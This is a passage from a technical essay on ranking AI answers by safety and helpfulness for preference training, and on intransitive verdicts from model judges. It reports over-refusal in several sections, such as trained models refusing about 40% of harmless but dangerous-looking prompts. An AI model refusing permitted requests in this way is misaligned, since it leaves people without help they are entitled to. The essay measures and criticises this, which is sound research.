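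The combined question is also harder, because raters must weigh safety against helpfulness. Two raters who agree that one answer is safer and the other more helpful can still disagree about which is better. With separate labels, they would agree on both, but the developers would not know which answer to prefer. So part of the gain in agreement comes from leaving the trade-off until later.

A rule that uses both the safety and helpfulness labels is affected by errors in either. If agreement on safety is independent of agreement on helpfulness, two raters will match on both labels for only 46% of pairs.

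### Training on each kind of label

For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers trained three small models on each kind of label. The table shows how often each model's answers after training beat its answers before training.

| Model | Combined labels: helpfulness | Separate labels: helpfulness | Combined labels: harmlessness | Separate labels: harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
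| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in all six comparisons, by between 0.4 and 5.9 percentage points. The gap was wider in BeaverTails, where GPT-4 judged the results. A model trained on separate labels won 86% of comparisons on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness, against 65% and 69% for a model trained on a combined ranking.

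But both studies changed the training method along with the labels. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers used the combined labels to train one reward model, which they then used to train the language model in the usual way. With the separate labels, they trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They also trained the cost model on the safe-or-unsafe labels, and this method adjusted the balance between helpfulness and harm during training.

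Dai and colleagues found that adjusting the weight on harm worked better than fixing it. They tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one attribute at the expense of the other, and even moderate weights did worse than the adjustable one. The models were trained on separate labels in every case, so at least some of the advantage comes from how the researchers combined the labels. To measure the effect of the labels alone, they would have to use the same training method for both kinds of label.

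### Choosing a rule for separate labels

Separate labels keep the trade-off visible but do not decide it. Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain, and raters agree on the following labels:

| Answer | Label | Safety rank | Helpfulness rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says only to call a plumber | Safe | 1 | 3 |
| Explains how to use a plunger | Safe | 2 | 2 |
| Gives a full guide to drain cleaners, but doesn't warn against mixing them | Unsafe | 3 | 1 |

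If the developers rank answers by safety first, the plumber answer wins. If they accept any safe answer and pick the most helpful of those, the plunger answer wins. If they rank by helpfulness first, the full guide wins. All three rules are transitive, so the developers still have to choose between them. With separate safety and helpfulness labels, they can try each rule without asking the raters again, which a single verdict would not allow.

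Dai and colleagues chose a limit on harm. The cost model gives each answer a score C, which is positive for unsafe answers and negative for safe ones, and the reward model gives it a helpfulness score R. Training looks for the highest average R that keeps the average C below a limit. In effect, it scores each answer as

R − λC

where λ is the current weight on harm. When the average cost is too high, λ rises. When the model is within the limit, λ can fall.

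For any fixed value of λ, this is a weighted total, so it cannot produce a cycle. But λ can change during training, and the order of two answers can change with it. Suppose the full guide has R = 3 and C = 1, and the plunger answer has R = 2 and C = −1. The guide scores higher when λ is 0.25 (2.75 to 2.25), but the plunger answer scores higher when λ is 1 (3 to 2).

Because the limit applies to the average, safe answers can also offset unsafe ones. If two answers have a cost of −1 each and a third has a cost of 2, the average is zero, which is within a limit of zero. After three rounds of training, with new adversarial prompts in the later rounds, the share of harmful answers on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method doesn't formally guarantee that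 the trained model will meet the limit.

### Clinicians' overall preferences

Some of the best evidence for telling raters to put safety first comes from medicine. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians chose the better of two answers without knowing which models had written them. They also graded answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A grade of −1 or −2 counts as a failure, which means the answer could mislead or endanger a patient.

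The 9,236 prompts covered 76 specialties and ranged from short questions to detailed case descriptions. The answers came from 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results do not describe the models of late 2026. Elhassan and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the clinicians' choices into a preference score for each model. These are five of the models:

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
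|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

GPT-OSS had the highest preference score and the highest rate of harmlessness failures. The scores imply that clinicians would prefer its answers to Llama's 79% of the time, even though GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness more than twice as often. Across the 12 models with published scores, preference and harmlessness failures are almost uncorrelated (−0.06). A chart in the paper gives a correlation of −0.61, which does not match the published scores.

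Elhassan and colleagues then measured how well different features predicted which answer a clinician preferred, using 5,168 comparisons with complete data. Their measure, McFadden's pseudo-R², is 0 for a prediction no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect one.

| Features used | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability given to the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and accuracy grades | 0.551 | 73% |
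| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusals and advice to seek urgent care | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

Length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features, predicted clinicians' preferences slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. Preferred answers were also longer on average. Among short answers, the models that clinicians preferred tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.62), but among long answers there was almost no correlation (0.01).

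Training a model on these preferences might therefore make its answers longer and more complete-looking but no safer. If even clinicians reward presentation this much, ordinary raters probably need an explicit instruction to put safety first.

### How often clinicians preferred the less safe answer

But a weak link between preference and safety has another possible explanation, which is that many pairs barely differ in safety. In such pairs, a strict safety-first order would leave the verdict largely to the rater's errors, as in the sunburn example. The clinicians' grades make it possible to check. The table compares the answer that each clinician preferred with the one they rejected, using that clinician's own grades:

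| | Preferred answer graded higher | Same grade | Preferred answer graded lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

When clinicians gave two answers different harmlessness grades, they chose the safer one 93% of the time. When their accuracy grades differed, they chose the more accurate one 97% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 46% of comparisons the preferred answer was no safer than the other, but in most of these the two answers had the same harmlessness grade.

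These figures only partly support the explanation based on ties. Ties on harmlessness were common, but most pairs differed by at least one grade, and in those pairs preferences followed safety closely.

The poor match between models' preference scores and failure rates may be due more to the prompts. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so a hard prompt doesn't put either at a disadvantage. But a model's failure rate goes up when it gets harder prompts, and the models did not all answer the same ones. Some had to read heart traces from images, where 87% of answers failed on accuracy. A model could therefore win most of its comparisons and still have a high failure rate. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using the failure rates to compare models directly.

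The surface features also partly reflect substance. They include clinicians' grades for completeness and clarity, and an answer that leaves out a warning is both less complete and less safe. Adding the harmlessness and accuracy grades to the surface features raises the pseudo-R² by only 0.143, and adding the surface features to those grades raises it by only 0.180, so the two groups overlap heavily.

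The grades are an imperfect check on preferences. Because the same clinicians gave both, someone who had already chosen an answer may have graded it more generously, which would make preferences look more closely tied to safety than they were. A five-point scale also hides small differences, so two answers with the same grade may or may not be equally dangerous. Only about a fifth of the comparisons have complete data.

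If the clinicians had used these grades to rank answers by harmlessness first and accuracy second, at most about 6% of their verdicts would have changed. When two answers tied on harmlessness, they would have compared accuracy. An instruction to compare safety directly, with no ties allowed, could change many more verdicts, because clinicians would have to pick a safer answer in the 42% of pairs they had graded as equally safe.

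Even a small share of changed verdicts could matter. Clinicians chose the answer with the lower harmlessness grade in about 200 comparisons. If some of those answers posed a serious risk to a patient, that would be a good reason to impose a priority order. The published figures don't show how large the differences in grade were.

Elhassan and colleagues also reversed a clinician's preference whenever the clinician had graded the other answer higher on either harmlessness or accuracy, and then recalculated the models' scores. This changed the ranking of the models considerably. But the rule does not work when one answer is more harmless and the other more accurate, because it then reverses the clinician's choice whichever answer they preferred. To correct such pairs consistently, the researchers would have to decide whether harmlessness or accuracy comes first.

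## Training pairs built by a safety-first rule: DPO-safe-first and SPA

Developers who have separate labels or grades for each answer can use software to apply the priority order. This removes the private exceptions a rater might make, so the outcome depends only on the rule and the labels.

Developers often train on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly, without a reward model, to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, scoring each answer by how much more likely it has become since training began.

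### The DPO-safe-first rule

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, built pairs with a simple rule as a baseline for their own method. They applied it to the separate labels in PKU-SafeRLHF. The rule, DPO-safe-first, has two parts:

- If both answers are safe, the more helpful one wins.
- Otherwise, the more harmless one wins.

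For the blocked drain in the previous section, the plunger answer therefore wins, because the plumber answer's small lead on safety no longer counts.

Ignoring small differences in this way does not cause the cycles that Tversky described, because the label "safe" belongs to a single answer and not to a pair. The rule is transitive if four conditions hold:

1. Each answer has the same safety label in every pair.
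2. The harmlessness comparison always puts a safe answer above an unsafe one.
3. Helpfulness comparisons between safe answers are transitive.
4. Harmlessness comparisons between unsafe answers are transitive.

The first two conditions place every safe answer above every unsafe one, so no cycle can contain both kinds. The other two conditions rule out cycles among safe answers and among unsafe answers.

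A single labelling mistake can break the second condition. Suppose S and T are safe and U is unsafe. S beats T on helpfulness, and T beats U on harmlessness, but a rater mistakenly marked U as more harmless than S. The program then produces a cycle. The third and fourth conditions can fail too, because raters compared these answers in pairs, and software that applies the order exactly will reproduce any cycle in their comparisons.

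### A safety-first rule without the safest model

Liang and colleagues compared DPO-safe-first with four other methods. Reward Soup trains one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then averages their weights. Safe RLHF, described in the previous section, sets a limit on average harm. BFPO is a variant of DPO that uses the safety labels in its loss. Their own method, Preference Vector, trains separate models to be more helpful, less helpful, more harmless and less harmless, then combines the differences in their weights.

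The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o scored helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. It also estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each answer to 817 benign factual questions was a refusal.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 0.189 | 31 hours |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 0.212 | 19 hours |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 0.065 | 1 hour |
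| DPO-safe-first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 0.067 | 1 hour |
| Preference Vector | 6.09 | 8.04 | 0.101 | 4 hours |

DPO-safe-first had the second-lowest harmlessness score for all three models in the study, even though its labels put safety first, so a safety-first rule for labels evidently does not guarantee a safe model. DPO-safe-first did better on a separate measure of toxic language, with the best result for two of the three models.

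The low refusal score is encouraging, but the training method may explain it. When Liang and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning in their own method, the refusal score for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.10 to 0.70, and the scores for the other two models rose almost as much. A fair test of the safety-first rule would keep the training method fixed and change only the rule.

The questions were also too easy to reveal much over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A model could answer ordinary factual questions and still refuse to explain how to sharpen a knife.

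### How SPA builds its pairs

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, use a strict priority order and no human labels. In their method, Self-Priority Alignment (SPA), a language model writes, grades and improves its own answers, then trains on the resulting pairs. Harmlessness or honesty comes first, and helpfulness second. With harmlessness on top, the steps are:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
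2. It grades each answer from 1 to 10 on harmlessness and helpfulness.
3. It reads all the answers and grades, writes one refined answer and grades that too.
4. A first filter drops the prompt unless the refined answer has higher grades than every sampled answer on both attributes.
5. A second filter drops the prompt if the grades vary too much or too little.
6. A program pairs the remaining answers. The answer with the higher harmlessness grade wins, and helpfulness decides if those grades are equal.
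7. The program drops any pair whose total gap, the difference in harmlessness plus the difference in helpfulness, is below a minimum.
8. Training gives each pair a weight based on the difference between the two answers' summed grades.

The second filter uses the variances and covariance of the harmlessness grades a and the helpfulness grades b. It keeps a prompt only if

0 < Var(a) × Var(b) − Cov(a, b)² ≤ limit

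In step 8, the weight of a pair is

w = (|sum of grades of preferred answer − sum of grades of rejected answer| / average difference)^α

The training loss is a version of SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for length so that longer answers have no built-in advantage. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues list the settings they tried: three or five sampled answers, a limit of 10 to 50 for the second filter, a minimum total gap of 2 to 4, and values of α from 1 to 4.

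Since each answer's grades are fixed, the pairs cannot form a cycle.

Huang and colleagues say they aim to reach a safety threshold before improving helpfulness, but their rule for pairs has no threshold. An answer graded 10 for harmlessness beats one graded 9, no matter how much less helpful it is. DPO-safe-first is closer to the stated aim, since it ranks answers by helpfulness when both are safe.

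### A near-tie with a large weight

Huang and colleagues do not report what happens to near-ties, but their formulas make it possible to work out an example. Suppose a user asks how to sharpen a kitchen knife, and the model grades its answers as follows:

| Answer | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Professional: says only to take the knife to a sharpener | 7 | 2 |
| Brief: gives short instructions and a warning | 7 | 5 |
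| Full: explains every step but leaves out a warning | 6 | 9 |
| Refined: explains every step and includes the warning | 8 | 10 |

The strict order is refined, brief, professional, full. The full answer loses every comparison because its harmlessness grade is one point too low. These are the six pairs, with weights for α = 2 and an average difference taken over these pairs alone:

| Preferred | Rejected | Total gap | Difference in sums | Weight |
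|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined | Professional | 9 | 9 | 3.24 |
| Refined | Brief | 6 | 6 | 1.44 |
| Refined | Full | 3 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Brief | Professional | 3 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Brief | Full | 5 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Professional | Full | 8 | 6 | 1.44 |

In the last pair, an answer graded (7,2) beats one graded (6,9). The total gap of 8 is well above the minimum, even though 7 of those points favour the losing answer. The sums are 9 and 15, and the formula ignores which is higher, so the difference of 6 gives the pair a large weight, four times that of the pair in which the refined answer beats the full one.

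More generally, the weights work against the priority order. If the winner is p points more harmless and q points less helpful, the difference in sums is |p − q|. With q = 7, this difference falls from 6 to 0 as the winner's lead on harmlessness grows from 1 point to 7. An answer graded (9,2) beats one graded (3,8), but the pair has no effect on training because both sums are 11. The priority order matters most in a pair like this, yet the pair with only a 1-point lead on harmlessness gets more weight.

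Neither filter targets near-ties. The first compares the refined answer with the sampled ones, so it keeps or drops all the pairs from a prompt together. In this example, the refined answer needs at least 8 for harmlessness and 10 for helpfulness, or the filter drops the prompt. The filter is more likely to keep a near-tie when the sampled answers have lower grades, because the refined answer can beat them more easily.

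The second filter would keep the example. The quantity it checks is 0.75 for the three sampled answers, well below 10, the lowest upper limit. If the harmlessness grades of the sampled answers differ by at most one point, this quantity cannot exceed about 7, so the upper limit never removes such a prompt. The lower limit does remove prompts whose sampled answers all have the same harmlessness grade, because Var(a) is then zero. The filter can therefore drop exact ties, where helpfulness would have determined the preference, and keep near-ties.

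However, the refined answer limits the damage because it beats every sampled answer on both attributes, so the attributes never conflict in pairs that include it. It appears in three of the six possible pairs when the model samples three answers, and in five of 15 when it samples five.

Requiring a minimum gap in harmlessness when the less helpful response wins would remove the near-tie from the training data. This requirement would not bring back cycles the way a tolerance can, because the program would drop the pair instead of letting helpfulness decide it.

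In the appendix, Huang and colleagues prove that a weighted total can reproduce the order if harmlessness has a large enough weight. But the proof uses a different loss from SPA's training, which gives a point of harmlessness the same weight as a point of helpfulness.

### SPA's results

Huang and colleagues tested SPA on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 300 or 400 training prompts and 500 test prompts per dataset. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10. For HoneSet, the first attribute was honesty instead of harmlessness.

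| Model and dataset | First attribute, before | First attribute, after | Helpfulness, before | Helpfulness, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PKU-SafeRLHF | 9.62 | 9.90 | 5.23 | 7.14 |
| Llama, WildGuard | 8.22 | 8.85 | 6.09 | 6.22 |
| Llama, HoneSet | 6.30 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 7.83 |
| Mistral, PKU-SafeRLHF | 8.83 | 9.76 | 7.53 | 8.39 |
| Mistral, WildGuard | 6.83 | 7.27 | 7.15 | 7.44 |
| Mistral, HoneSet | 5.81 | 7.18 | 7.62 | 7.82 |

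Both scores rose in every case, so near-ties did not make the models less helpful on average. The models also kept their general ability, with scores on MMLU, a knowledge test, staying within two percentage points of the originals and scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test, rising in three of four cases.

Helpfulness was lower without the weights in all six cases, most clearly for Llama on WildGuard (5.45 without them, 6.22 with them). The pairs with the refined answer may explain this, since many of them have large differences in sums and favour an answer that is better on both attributes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the two filters lowered helpfulness by 0.15 points for Llama and 0.18 for Mistral, and harmlessness by slightly less.

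But it is doubtful that the strict order itself produced the gains. For comparison, Huang and colleagues also built pairs using weighted totals of harmlessness and helpfulness, and trained on them with the same weighted loss:

| How answers rank, Llama on PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 6:4 | 9.87 | 6.14 |
| Weights of 7:3 | 9.80 | 5.94 |
| Weights of 8:2 | 9.30 | 6.85 |
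| Weights of 9:1 | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| SPA's strict order | 9.90 | 7.14 |

On grades from 1 to 10, weights of 9:1 rank answers as the strict order does, except for a tie when one answer leads by one point on harmlessness and trails by nine on helpfulness. Yet SPA scored almost a full point higher on helpfulness than the 9:1 weights, probably because of other parts of the method, such as the refined answers and the filters. Self-Criticism, another method without human labels, scored higher than SPA on helpfulness (7.68) but lower on harmlessness (9.65).

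Other results suggest that SPA can make a model somewhat less helpful. When Llama was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested on WildGuard, its harmlessness score rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but its helpfulness score fell from 6.11 to 5.26. When Llama was trained on WildGuard, GPT-4o found its answers more helpful than the original model's in 41% of direct comparisons and less helpful in 44%, even though its average helpfulness score had risen. Declining more harmful requests could also lower helpfulness, so these results do not prove that the model became too cautious.

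Huang and colleagues also trained models only to imitate the winning answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, Llama's helpfulness score on WildGuard fell from 6.09 to 3.20, as one would expect if the winning answers were very cautious. But with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, it rose from 5.94 to 6.42. This large disagreement between judges makes the result hard to interpret.

The evaluation could not detect over-refusal because it had no separate set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Average scores can also hide a loss on a few prompts. To measure the effect of near-ties, Huang and colleagues would need to count the pairs in which a much more helpful answer lost by one point on harmlessness, then train again without those pairs.

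### Refusals of harmless requests

Another method, SafeDPO, starts with existing pairs and changes as few as possible. According to *BSO* (2026), it reverses a pair if the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe. It can also require a larger margin between the two answers when only one is safe. CDPO, an earlier method that *BSO* also describes, instead relabels pairs using a weighted total of helpfulness and harm.

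In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) present their method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning with safety constraints. They found that it substantially improved safety while keeping helpfulness competitive. In their slides, they report safety close to 100%, but "at the cost of conservativeness".

Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, measured refusals directly on prompts that seem dangerous but are harmless. Their software ranks verdicts on whole answers instead of separate attributes. From best to worst, the verdicts are:

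1. Helpful compliance
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance
4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful compliance

This order puts harmful answers last without always favouring the most cautious answer. If a user asks how to sharpen a knife, a good answer ranks first and a refusal ranks fourth.

A language model classifies the prompt by topic and by whether it asks for a method or steps. It also classifies each answer by features such as whether it is a refusal. Eight fixed rules then turn these classifications into a verdict on each answer. The program uses the same prompt classification for every answer, so each answer has one verdict and the labels are transitive. Two answers with the same verdict produce no training pair.

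Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B with DPO on 465 pairs. Helpful compliance was preferred to an unjustified refusal in 373 of them, and a justified refusal was preferred to harmful compliance in 90. Across five training runs, the model refused an average of 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts that looked dangerous and 85.0% of 655 toxic ones. Lyu and Rahmani note that these rates do not show whether the labels improved the model's behaviour.

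They also had the same language model judge the answers directly, using plain-language descriptions of the rules. Its verdicts reversed 93 of the 443 labels in the comparison. A model trained on the judge's labels refused 45.6% of the harmless prompts, compared with 40.5% for one trained on the program's labels. The refusal rates for toxic prompts were almost identical. Applying the order by software therefore reduced over-refusal in this test, but the researchers chose the pairs using the program's own labels, so the result may not hold for other pairs.

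The program can still apply the rules to a wrong classification. On 200 prompts that six people had also classified, the language model wrongly found a request for step-by-step instructions in 43 and never missed a real one. For example, if a user asks about cleaning with bleach and the model classifies the topic as chemistry and the question as a request for steps, the rules treat a refusal as justified and any substantive answer as harmful, even one that gives only safe advice.

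## Model judges given written criteria: how often they still form cycles

A model judge that reads two answers and picks a winner can form cycles, unlike a program that applies a priority order to fixed grades. It also costs little to have a model judge compare every pair among three or more answers, so researchers can count its cycles. They could not do this with NVIDIA's data, which had only two answers per prompt.

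### One set of verdicts, several rates

To count cycles, researchers only need to know how many comparisons each answer won. In three answers without a cycle, exactly one beats both of the others. An answer with w wins is the winner of w(w − 1)/2 such triples, so for n answers

number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all answers

Suppose a judge compares seven answers and ranks them consistently, except that the worst answer beats the best. The answers have 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins. In a triple without a cycle, one answer beats the other two. Counting these triples by their winner gives 10 + 10 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 30 of the 35 triples, so the other five form cycles.

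Researchers have reported cycles in several ways, and the same 21 verdicts give very different figures:

| What the researchers count | Result |
|---|---|
| Triples that form a cycle | 14% |
| Triples that form a cycle, among those where the first two verdicts form a chain (A beats B, B beats C) | 33% on average |
| Answers that belong to at least one cycle | 100% |
| Prompts with at least one cycle | 100% |

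The second figure is higher than the first because it leaves out most of the consistent triples. If A beats B and C also beats B, comparing A with C cannot produce a cycle, so the researchers skip the triple.

Researchers can estimate how often a judge forms cycles without having it compare every pair. Pokharel and colleagues had their judges compare a random 40% of pairs. Only about 6% of triples then have verdicts on all three pairs, but the share of these that are cycles is still an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples.

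### Ties and the order of the answers

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two OpenAI models, both now superseded, on the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. Each judge compared every pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probability it gave to each answer. They treated averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties. They counted every set of three verdicts that no ranking could produce, including contradictions that involve ties.

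The table shows how often this happened, with and without the rule for ties. Without it, nearly all the contradictions are full cycles.

| Models that wrote the three answers | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart in quality | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One strong, two similar | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
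| Two similar, one weak | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All similar | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were most often contradictory when the models it compared were similar in quality, as one would expect if near-ties cause contradictions. GPT-3.5-Turbo looks much worse than GPT-4-Turbo when ties are counted, but about as good when they are excluded.

This is because GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly chose answers by their position. For more than 96% of instructions, swapping the two answers reversed at least one of its three verdicts. Averaging the probabilities from both orders cancels this bias and leaves many of them near 50%, which the researchers count as ties. If ties aren't allowed, a small remaining preference decides the verdict. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may be another fixed bias, such as a preference for longer answers, which would be transitive. A low rate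 of full cycles is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

The order of the answers affected GPT-4-Turbo too. When it compared three similar models, it chose the same winner in all three pairs after the answers were swapped for 217 of the 805 instructions, and only one of these instructions led to a contradiction. The other 588 led to 67 contradictions. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias contributes to the contradictions but is not their only cause. Position bias and contradictions may also have a common cause, because a judge is more likely to change its verdict after a swap when the answers are almost equally good.

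Showing GPT-4-Turbo each pair in both orders and averaging the results reduced its contradictions by 17% to 44% compared with showing each pair once in a random order. The reduction was smallest for similar models. The same method made GPT-3.5-Turbo slightly worse because so many of its averages became ties.

Contradictions on single instructions mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over the whole benchmark. They found no full cycle in the overall win rates of 20 models. When they used a single random order per pair, they did find one, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

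The ranking depended on the baseline even without full cycles, as it could have in OpenAI's evaluation of InstructGPT. Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models by win rate, using each one in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. Comparing all the models with one another and fitting a Bradley-Terry model instead raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.950 to 0.964, after adjusting for length.

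### Cycles on a single attribute

A judge can form cycles even when the prompt names only one attribute. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four models compared eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. For each comparison, the judge had to answer A or B to show which of two summaries was better on one attribute. The researchers asked about every pair three times. They do not describe swapping the order of the summaries.

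| Attribute | Triples that form a cycle | Articles with at least one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.8% to 4.1% | 33% to 50% |
| Consistency with the article | 1.2% to 3.6% | 37% to 63% |
| Fluency | 2.4% to 3.4% | 53% to 67% |
| Relevance | 1.1% to 2.9% | 37% to 53% |

The two columns describe the same verdicts, although they look contradictory. Eight summaries make 56 triples, so even if only 0.8% of triples are cyclic, there is almost one cycle for every two articles. Sixteen summaries would make 560 triples, and at the same rate most articles would probably have a cycle. The second column therefore depends as much on the number of summaries as on the judge.

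Gupta and Kumar argue that the averages hide a few very bad cases. When Mistral Small 3.1 judged the coherence of eight summaries of one article, 17 of the 56 triples formed cycles. The maximum possible is 20, and deciding each comparison by coin toss would produce 14 on average.

Fluency had some of the highest cycle rates. Almost all the summaries were fluent, so the judges often had to choose between near-ties. Each prompt named only one attribute, so these cycles cannot come from conflicts between named attributes. A priority order cannot break a cycle within a single attribute, as with instruction following in NVIDIA's list.

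Removing the cycles afterwards did not improve the rankings overall. Gupta and Kumar reversed as few coherence verdicts as possible to make each judge's verdicts transitive, then compared the resulting ranking of the eight summarisation systems with a human ranking. Compared with ranking the systems by number of wins, this increased agreement with the human ranking for one judge, reduced it for another and made no difference for the other two.

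Grading each summary separately would have prevented cycles, but the judges' grades were often far from the human ones. Gupta and Kumar calculated how wide a range around a judge's grade had to be to include the human grade at least 90% of the time. On a five-point scale, the range covered about three grades for relevance and almost all five for fluency. Ranking summaries by a judge's fluency grades would give a transitive order with little connection to what people thought.

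### Small differences and conflicting attributes

*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher rate, 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but this is a share of answers rather than triples. The judge compared answers from seven models in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. They then looked for groups of three or more answers in which a path of wins and ties leads from every answer to every other, and excluded groups where all the answers tie. The 68% is the share of answers in the remaining groups.

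The figure rose to 77% when the prompt also allowed the judge to declare a tie. If a judge ranks seven answers consistently but ties the best with the worst, that one tie puts all seven in such a group, although no three of them form a full cycle.

Yu and colleagues expect a judge to form cycles in two situations. In the first, as in Tversky's experiments, the differences between neighbouring answers are too small for the judge to notice. In the second, as in the wasp-nest example, three attributes conflict and the judge prefers whichever answer is better on two of them.

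A fixed priority order directly addresses the second situation, so it would help to know how many cycles each situation causes. Yu and colleagues offer both as explanations but don't count the cycles from each.

They did test a different remedy, removing contradictory verdicts from a judge's training data. They had Qwen2.5-Max judge answers from 14 other models and used its verdicts to train a smaller judge. Within each tangled group, they ranked the answers by their number of wins and dropped the verdicts that contradicted that ranking, about 20% of the data. The share of answers in tangled groups fell from 64% to 51% on average. Dropping a random 20% had little effect.

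The smaller judge's agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, so making a judge more transitive evidently does not make it much more accurate.

### Whether written criteria help

Xu and colleagues also tested whether written criteria reduce contradictions. For each instruction, GPT-4-Turbo first wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions about what a good answer should do. It then judged the answers with or without this checklist. The prompts also varied in whether the judge explained its reasoning before choosing and whether it could declare a tie. The table covers the three similar models, with 805 instructions for each prompt.

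| Prompt | Instructions where all three winners survived a swap | Contradictions, near-even verdicts as ties | Contradictions, without that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning first, with checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning first, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning first, with checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

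The drop from 68 to 64, which Xu and colleagues describe as a slight improvement, could easily be chance. Even if the checklist had fixed four instructions and spoiled none, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in eight. Without the rule for near-even verdicts, the checklist did not change the number. When the judge reasoned first, there were more contradictions with the checklist, most clearly when the judge could also declare ties.

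Reasoning made the judge less sensitive to position but more than doubled the contradictions. Ties can explain only part of this, because the count also doubled, from 23 to 47, without the rule for near-even verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict with the checklist. They also suspect that the checklists were too coarse to separate similar answers.

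A judge that added up its yes answers for each response would never form a cycle. A judge that counted how many questions each response won would not form one either, because with yes-or-no questions the difference in wins equals the difference in totals. The cycles show that GPT-4-Turbo was not adding up fixed answers to the checklist, and the prompt did not require it to.

The other evidence on written criteria concerns accuracy. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury collected 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions and tested three judges on a sample. GPT-4o agreed with the human preference 69.4% of the time, and 69.8% when the prompt defined nine attributes, such as completeness, coherence and factuality. The researchers do not report how often GPT-4o formed cycles when given the definitions.

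Jahan and colleagues report violation rates for the judges without written criteria: 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three. The rates exclude triples in which the first two verdicts don't form a chain, so a judge that tosses coins would score 50%, twice its share of cycles among all triples. If the answers in each triple were in no particular order, the three rates would correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples, close to the range in the summary study.

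Jahan and colleagues also scored each answer separately on the nine attributes, mostly with software tools and model-based graders, and fitted one set of weights to the human preferences. The weighted total, which cannot produce cycles, predicted the human choice 68.3% of the time. The judges did about as well, so requiring transitivity barely reduced accuracy on these data. The fitted weights are not a priority order, though. Coherence and completeness counted most, factuality counted for little, and relevance had a negative weight.

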